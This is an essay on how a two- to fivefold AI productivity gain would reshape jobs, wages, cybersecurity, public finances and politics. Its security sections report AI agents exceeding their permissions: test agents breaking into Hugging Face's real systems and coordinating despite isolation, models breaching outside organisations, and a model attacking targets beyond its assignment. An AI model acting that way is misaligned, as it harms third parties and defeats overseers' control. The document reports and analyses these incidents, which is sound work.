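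In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer the best-developed alternative explanation. They argue that remote work makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people with experience. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

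When Lambert and Schindler considered AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring about equally well. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. To illustrate the size of the remote-work effect, they compared financial analysts with carpenters, who can rarely work from home. Relative to carpentry, about one in every 20 new hires for analyst jobs has shifted from junior to senior.

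They also found that firms and regions that offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers. Their measure of which firms had adopted AI was weaker, which limits the comparison, but their simulations suggest that it would have to be implausibly poor to produce the result by itself.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring gives some further support to the remote work explanation, but less than its supporters claim. The newsletter Forked Lightning, in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But Lambert and Schindler, using the same data, describe a break in late 2022.

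Unemployment figures add a third kind of evidence. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly survey of American households to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. Their unemployment rate always rises in June, July and August, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

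They found no spike in unemployment in 2026 and no significant rise relative to either group. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking adds almost two percentage points to the rate, but it didn't change the result. Unemployment was somewhat higher in occupations suited to remote work. This test is important because 2026 may be the first year AI was common enough at work to affect a whole graduating class. But three months of survey data could easily miss a small effect.

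A shortage of jobs in exposed occupations won't necessarily raise unemployment if young people take other work. Many seem to have done so, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell only 1.9%. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 42% of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, working in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Underemployment was also common before AI, so this figure alone is not evidence of an AI effect, but it shows how many graduates can be in such jobs without being counted as unemployed.

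Other results weaken the case that AI is reducing entry-level employment. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of 21,000 American firms in which entry-level employment at the heaviest AI spenders grew 12% in the two years after they adopted it, though successful firms may have more money for both AI and new staff. Karger and colleagues cite Danish data in which early-career employment also declined, but not noticeably more at firms that had adopted AI.

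AI probably accounts for some of the decline in junior hiring, though nobody has reliably isolated its share. The best reason to suspect AI is that the gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026. That was years after the large shift to remote work, and Lambert and Schindler's data, which end in 2025, don't cover all of it. The two causes may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned junior office jobs into separate, written tasks, which made them easier to give to AI.

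### Forecasts of jobs and wealth

For employment, the survey by Karger and colleagues focuses on labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States it was 62.6% in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects it to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050.

The economists attribute about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Much of the rest reflects an ageing population. Even in the slow scenario, they expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, about four percentage points higher than in the rapid one.

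The forecast unemployment rate of 6% is well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 could come within five years. But people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so participation could fall a long way while unemployment stays moderate. Amodei's warning hasn't come true so far. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now.

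Participants expect larger changes in wealth than in employment. In the rapid scenario, the median respondent expects the richest 10% of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Their share last reached 80% in 1939.

These employment forecasts come from economists who expect output to grow far too slowly to double in ten years, so the figures don't directly apply to a 2x to 5x gain. The effects of such a gain could be larger, or the extra growth could create more work than the economists assume.

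### Ten years or one year

An occupation can absorb a gain over ten years that would be devastating if it came in one year. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and 5% of workers leave the occupation each year to retire or do something else. The table shows how many workers would have to lose their jobs.

| Productivity gain | Over ten years | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, so employment falls 29% | Employment falls 3.4% a year. Nobody has to be laid off, but firms hire about two-thirds fewer people | 24% of workers are laid off |
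| 5x, so employment falls 55% | Employment falls 7.7% a year. Firms hire nobody and lay off about 20% of the original workforce over the decade | 50% of workers are laid off |

In the gradual 2x case, people who already have jobs are fairly safe, but young people have more trouble finding work because firms stop replacing those who leave. This matches the ADP records, where hiring fell and departures did not rise. A large change may therefore be under way even when there are few layoffs.

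Entering the job market at a bad time can lower a worker's earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The gap took about ten years to close.

Established workers who lose their jobs tend to lose more income when many others are also looking for work. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, estimated the effect of mass layoffs on American men with at least three years in their job. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost about 1.4 years of their previous earnings over their lifetimes, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. The layoffs were similar, but people had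 more trouble finding comparable work in a weak economy.

If AI displaced the same number of translators, clerks and programmers in one year instead of ten, more of them would compete for the same vacancies at once. This is the strongest reason to think the speed of AI's gains matters apart from their size. Recessions also put many people out of work at once, but they reduce spending, whereas an AI boom might raise it. Even so, new demand for nurses or electricians would not quickly help a 50-year-old clerk, who would have to retrain.

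New jobs also take time to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026) uses American records from 1978 onwards to distinguish employment at existing firms from employment at firms that entered later. An existing firm can cut staff as soon as a new tool works, while a new firm first has to find money, customers and premises. If the change took one year, most of the losses would come before most of the new jobs.

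Retraining helps displaced workers, but slowly. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some had case officers more willing to approve retraining, so he could compare otherwise similar people. Those who received support earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly benefit shrank. But an earlier government evaluation of the same programme found that participants still earned less than comparable workers after four years.

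Wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. Karger and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive in which it shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, or almost four months, and raised total earnings by more than $18,000.

Both approaches depend on suitable jobs existing at the end. Someone who trains for two years needs the new occupation to outlast the course, which would be a reasonable bet if the transition took ten years but not if it took one. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a retraining programme to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. That would reverse less than a third of the decline they expect by then.

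The effects would also differ between people in the same occupation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups are exposed to AI and which could adapt if they lost their jobs. A programmer with savings in a large city and a clerk in a small town may be equally exposed, but the clerk could find it much harder to adapt to losing a job.

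### Wages if AI can do nearly all work

Total pay could rise a great deal under the labour-share arithmetic, but that arithmetic doesn't show what would keep labour's share from falling. With a 2x to 5x gain, people may still do the work that limits the economy's output, its weak links. As AI makes everything else more plentiful, the people who do that work can ask for higher pay. They lose that bargaining power if AI and robots can do their work too.

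In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and model what happens to wages as machines take over ever more complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages could also fall before then, while people can still do some things that machines can't, if automation displaces workers faster than the economy can build machines and workplaces for them to use.

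Karger and colleagues describe another of Korinek's models, in which wages collapse unless governments redistribute income, even though productivity grows by more than 18% a year. At 18% a year, productivity would rise about 5.2-fold in ten years, just above the top of the 2x to 5x range. The same fivefold gain could make workers several times richer in one economy and take away most of their pay in another.

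In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some less essential work. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job.

Suppose one hour on a chip can replace one hour of an accountant's work. If chip time costs $3 an hour, no employer will pay an equally good accountant more than $3. But if chips are scarce and an hour of chip time is worth $50 in medical research, using that hour for accounting means giving up $50. The accountant can then earn up to $50 an hour, even though a machine could do the job.

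A labour share close to zero doesn't have to mean lower pay either. If output grew 20-fold and the share fell from 60% to 6%, total pay would double. Whether workers would think the smaller share was fair is a separate, political question.

Korinek and Restrepo's results depend more on a few assumptions than on the growth rate. The most important is whether machines can do all essential work, including physical work. If they can, wages depend on how much computing power and machinery it takes to replace a person, and on how valuable the other uses of those machines are. Scarce land or energy would leave workers worse off, because owners of the scarce resource would collect more of the gains. A lasting preference for human teachers, carers or performers would help, but these jobs could employ everyone only if customers spent a large part of their income on them.

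People have to plan their careers without knowing which assumptions about AI will hold. In his Seoul talk, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that someone who expects AI to replace nearly all work might sensibly try to build wealth before their skills lose value, while someone who expects AI to amplify human work should develop skills that complement it. He takes the second view and warns that people who choose wealth could waste their best years for learning. But people who have only their skills would have nothing to fall back on if wages collapsed.

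## What a 2x to 5x gain would change in security

The faster AI improves, the less time displaced workers have to retrain. In security, the speed of improvement also determines how much weaker a country or company becomes if it falls a few months behind.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two countries develop AI along the same path, but one is six months behind the other. If capability followed the 2x to 5x path, the leader's AI would be 3.5% to 8.4% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon has recently done, the leader's AI would be 2.8 times as capable. The general rule is

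leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Advantage at 2x in ten years | Advantage at 5x in ten years | Advantage if capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6% | 1.4% | 19% |
| 4 months | 2.3% | 5.5% | 100% |
| 6 months | 3.5% | 8.4% | 183% |
| 10 months | 5.9% | 14% | 466% |

The 2x to 5x range forecasts productivity, though, not capability. An economy might take ten years to double its output per hour while AI's hacking ability doubles every few months, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for firms to reorganise. Gradual economic growth therefore doesn't guarantee that leads will stay small. A time horizon 2.8 times as long doesn't make a country 2.8 times as powerful. It might make little difference, or it might be just enough for the country to break into networks its rival can't defend.

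Fast growth makes a race more dangerous because a company that pauses for safety falls further behind. If two companies are level and one spends a month on extra safety tests, the other gets at most 1.4% ahead on the gradual paths, but 19% ahead if capability doubles every four months. If progress keeps accelerating, as on the path Chan and colleagues calculated, the same lead in months gives a growing advantage in capability. A government that expected this could conclude that it had to skip the tests, or sabotage the leader while it still could.

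Forethought thinks a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country, most likely the United States, or even in one company. The winner would be whoever started with the most AI chips and the best algorithms. If progress also required better chips, power would be spread more widely, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all essential to the chip industry. If progress required building many more factories, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would matter more.

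A lead is useful only if the leader can act on it before rivals catch up. If AI designs a new weapon but factories need a year to produce it, a rival six months behind will have the same design before the first weapons are ready. A long lead can also leave time for caution, since a company six months ahead could spend five months on safety and still be first. The most dangerous case is therefore a hard takeoff in which the leaders are close together, or don't know how close they are.

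### How far open and Chinese models trail

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat larger. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a version of the index built for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

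The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

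If capability doubles every four months, a gap of four to seven months makes the leader's AI 2 to 3.4 times as capable. That is a meaningful advantage, but rivals could still catch up. The true lead could be longer, because these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use. It could also disappear suddenly if someone stole the leading model.

Price matters as well as ability. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker looking for the weakest of a thousand targets might prefer seventy attempts with V4-Pro to one with a closed model. This fits the prediction in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that AI will make hostile groups faster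 and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, but won't change what they want.

### Attackers, defenders and the backlog of flaws

AI can help people both find and repair flaws in software, so its effect on security depends on which speeds up more. Suppose researchers and attackers together find 100 flaws a month and software companies repair 100. If AI raises the number found to 300 and the number repaired to 200, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws grows by 100 a month and reaches 1,200 after a year. Everyone is less safe, even though repairs have doubled. If both numbers had tripled, the backlog would not have grown.

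The backlog need not grow forever, because a piece of software contains a limited number of flaws. If it has 3,600 that AI can find, the search ends after 12 months and repairs catch up six months later, leaving the software safer than before. This is the best reason to think that defenders will eventually gain more than attackers. But it assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and AI is also helping programmers write far more code.

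AI capabilities that help attackers have been improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with an 80% success rate, called their time horizon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even that faster trend.

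AISI doesn't know whether those two models mark a new trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and for most tasks it relies on experts' guesses of how long the work takes. It also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes older and newer models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do. Without the limit, the newer models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

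AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

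Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thinks the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

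One clear advantage for defenders is that they can use the best closed models before comparable open ones exist. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. The NCSC expects open models with abilities similar to Astra's during 2027. If a new closed model finds 1,200 flaws and companies repair 200 a month, they need six months. They would finish in time if a comparable open model came out after seven months, but if it came out after four, attackers could use it while 400 flaws were still open.

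Some defenders are already using that time. AISI says they have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes work on using such models to defend British government systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't adapt in the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its tactics.

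The critic's point about diffusion is the stronger of the two over the next few years. The NCSC wants organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair or monitor. AI can write a repair quickly, but a hospital still has to check that it won't interrupt patient care, and someone has to pay to replace old equipment. Attackers don't face these weak links, so they could gain most of AI's benefit years before the average defender does, even if defenders have the advantage in the end.

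### A biology trial with few successes

The worry in biology is that AI could give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

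Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial is too small to show that AI is useless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI might have almost doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best.

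AISI's results are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Both results can be true, because AI writes plans well, but a person without the practical skill to carry out even an excellent plan may still fail. Gradual progress in AI could leave this lack of skill as an obstacle for some time, but better coaching or automated laboratories might remove it.

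Developers are more concerned about trained people than about novices. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. No published laboratory trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models.

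### When AI agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, AISI reported that its own AI research system had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people", according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

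None of these systems was far beyond human ability, and no takeoff was under way, so the incidents show that AI can already harm outsiders when developers fail to contain it. They also show that large numbers of agents can make one failure much worse. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing hacking tasks. METR concluded that those agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is somewhat reassuring about their aims but did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

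People are also using AI in deliberate attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither report explains how much the AI contributed, so the attackers might have succeeded without it.

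OpenAI appeared to quickly correct one of the faults behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

But a different test gave the opposite result. The Next Web reported later in September that when AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. A developer can stop a fault from appearing in one test within weeks, but finding out whether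 it is really gone may take much longer.

### Time to find and correct faults

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and just under eight weeks to publish results from its new test. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. The table shows how much capability would grow in each of these periods. The last column assumes a doubling every two weeks, roughly the pace at the end of Chan and colleagues' accelerating path.

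| Time needed | 2x in ten years | 5x in ten years | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days to identify the cause | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |
| 8 weeks to test a correction | 1.1% | 2.5% | 38% | 16x |
| 5 months to build a hard test | 2.9% | 6.9% | 2.4x | About 1,900x |

On the 2x and 5x paths, a corrected system is almost as capable as the one that failed, so engineers can be fairly confident that the old test still applies. If capability doubles every four months, a test that takes five months to build will be used on models more than twice as capable as those its designers had in mind. Something like this happened with Zero Energy. If capability doubled every two weeks, the correction would apply to a system the company had already replaced several times. AI could help build tests and corrections faster, but people would need a reason to trust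 its work, and checking it would also take time.

Governments may find it even harder to keep up, because faster technological progress would not make people think faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier.

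A 2x to 5x gain in ten years is faster by this standard than it sounds. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, productivity takes 35 years to double and 81 years to rise fivefold. If events sped up in proportion, a 13-day crisis would last less than four days in the 2x case and about 38 hours in the 5x case. The comparison is rough, since crises don't necessarily speed up with productivity, but it suggests that a fivefold gain would put governments under almost as much pressure as a century of change in a decade.

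Gradual growth would give governments more chances to correct their mistakes. If a new security law takes two years to pass and put into effect, a government could make about five successive attempts in ten years. In a hard takeoff, it would have time for one attempt at most, and would have to start before it knew what the law needed to prevent.

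## What a 2x to 5x gain would change in politics

Governments would also need those ten years to change how they raise and share money. A country that becomes two to five times as productive could afford almost any programme now under discussion, but the extra income wouldn't automatically reach the treasury or the people who lose from the change.

### Public debt and interest rates

If a government owes a year's output, and output doubles while the debt does not grow, it then owes half a year's output. After a fivefold rise, it owes a fifth. But governments pay interest on their debts, and most of them keep borrowing. If a government borrows only to pay interest, then

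new debt ratio = old debt ratio × ((1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate))^years

Both rates are after inflation. The table starts with a debt of 100% of yearly output and assumes steady working hours, so output grows as fast as productivity. The last column adds a yearly deficit, before interest, of 3% of output.

| Output after ten years | Debt does not grow | 2% interest, no other borrowing | 5% interest and a 3% deficit |
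|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22x (ordinary growth) | 82% | 100% | 168% |
| 2x | 50% | 61% | 109% |
| 5x | 20% | 24% | 52% |

A twofold gain may not reduce the burden of government debt, because interest rates could well rise. AI companies would borrow to build data centres and power stations, competing with governments for loans, and households that expect to be much richer would have less reason to save. Higher rates would raise a government's interest bill gradually, since it pays the old rate on each bond until it has to replace it. A boom would probably help the budget for some years before interest costs caught up.

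### Taxes that follow wages

Payroll tax revenue rises with wages rather than output, so it depends on labour's share of income. The next table uses an output of 100 for today and an assumed payroll tax of 12%. The two labour shares after the gain are illustrative.

| | Today | 2x gain, labour share falls to 50% | 5x gain, labour share falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay | 60 | 100 | 150 |
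| Payroll tax revenue | 7.2 | 12 | 18 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 7.2% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Income from capital | 40 | 100 | 350 |
| Extra tax on capital income that restores revenue to 7.2% of output | None | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| A tenth of capital income | 4 | 10 | 35 |

Revenue rises in both cases, so a government could afford what it buys today. Budget pressure comes from spending that grows with the economy, such as the salaries of nurses and teachers. Revenue also depends on who receives the extra pay. The American Social Security tax applies only up to a yearly earnings limit, so a raise for someone already above it adds nothing to that tax's revenue.

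The extra tax on capital income looks small even in the fivefold case, but it would be hard to collect because companies can move profits to countries with lower rates. A tax on consumption would be harder to avoid and would raise money whether people spent wages or dividends, but it would also fall on workers whose pay had dropped.

In a hard takeoff, the timing of taxes and benefits would be a bigger problem for governments than the total amounts. Laid-off workers stop paying tax and start claiming benefits within weeks. The companies that replace them may owe little tax at first, because they can deduct the cost of their chips and buildings from their profits. A government could therefore face a large deficit in the same year the country became much richer.

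### Wage insurance, capital taxes and public ownership

Wage insurance suits gradual growth. A clerk who moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one might receive half the difference, or $7,500 a year. Payments start only when the clerk finds new work, so the scheme helps little in a year when millions of people are looking for jobs at once.

Tax credits for employers who keep their staff have a similar limit. A $5,000 credit can preserve a job if replacing the worker with AI would save the firm $4,000 a year, but not if it would save $50,000. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises a June essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports both measures and long-term income support. In the essay, he promises "substantial financial backing" for a framework on job displacement. Of these measures, only income support would help much if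 AI displaced most workers within a year.

Capital taxes could work on either path, provided the law is in place before the profits arrive. Public ownership is closer to insurance, because the payments grow fastest when labour's share of income falls, which is when people would need them most. Suppose a public fund receives a tenth of all capital income, as in the last row of the table, in a country that produces $80,000 per person. It could pay everyone $3,200 a year today, $8,000 after the twofold gain and $28,000 after the fivefold one. But the government has to acquire the shares early, since they will become expensive once investors expect a takeoff.

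Anthropic has made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, and Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that this is a substantial cost to the company. A stake in one company pays off only if that company succeeds, so a national fund could hold shares across the whole market instead of guessing which companies will succeed.

### How AI could concentrate power

People with power usually depend on many others. A president who wants to defy a court needs soldiers and officials to obey, and a company that breaks the law needs its staff to keep quiet. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did their work, whoever controlled the systems could act without their consent, and strikes would lose their force.

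Competition is the main argument against this fear. If many companies and governments have similar AI, none can easily dominate the others, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But a model anyone can download is of limited use to people who can't afford the chips to run a million copies of it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up.

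Americans will elect a Congress five times and a president three times in the ten years after 2026. If AI's owners gained too much influence, voters would have several chances to tax them, break up their companies or remove the politicians who protected them. The first federal general election after 2026 is in 2028, so a takeoff that began and ended in 2027 would be over before voters could respond to it.

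Slower change is also dangerous, because over ten years owners can use their growing wealth to lobby for favourable rules without any single step causing alarm. This is easier to reverse than a sudden seizure of power, but only if voters notice while their votes still matter.

Regulation can also help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting leading AI companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out. He has also opened an investigation into these companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

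### Voters, parties and laws

It is hard to tell how much voters care about AI. NPR reported this year that many recent graduates blame it for a harder job market. The Republican Party lost ground in November's midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but voters had many reasons besides AI for their choices.

The clearest political dispute is over whether states may regulate AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That same year, supporters of federal "preemption" tried to block such state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Amodei opposed this. He now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

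His company's record is less clear. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. According to Mowshowitz, it was a variation on the proposed Frontier Act and would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Laws that ask companies to describe their own precautions can also produce little more than a document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate set of commitments to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its main safety policy outside it.

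The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would require developers of the most powerful models to publish a risk report every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

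### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

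His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that this includes desks, badges and company laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because there are legal obstacles to such agreements.
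3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow subjects such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, and Altman promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk replied in three words. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

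That last criticism has some basis, because Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead. He supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and says American companies should not slow down if Chinese ones are free to continue. He hopes a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

### What Anthropic has done since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

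Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* sets out the main commitments and the reasons not to take them at face value. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

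If each round of the feedback loop takes 90 days and a new model contributes nothing to the next one during the wait, the effect is easy to calculate.

| Wait before using the new model | Length of each round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2.0 |

A 90-day wait would at most halve the speed of the loop. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's 14-day rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides which projects qualify.

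Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the delay. The company had already told investors in October that it was postponing a model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it also suggests Anthropic would have delayed the model without any new policy on pacing. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts, but Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

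According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time and proposed that companies use this to judge the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It would be difficult to use by itself as a speed limit, because companies can also make models more capable after pretraining.

### Whether a few years would help

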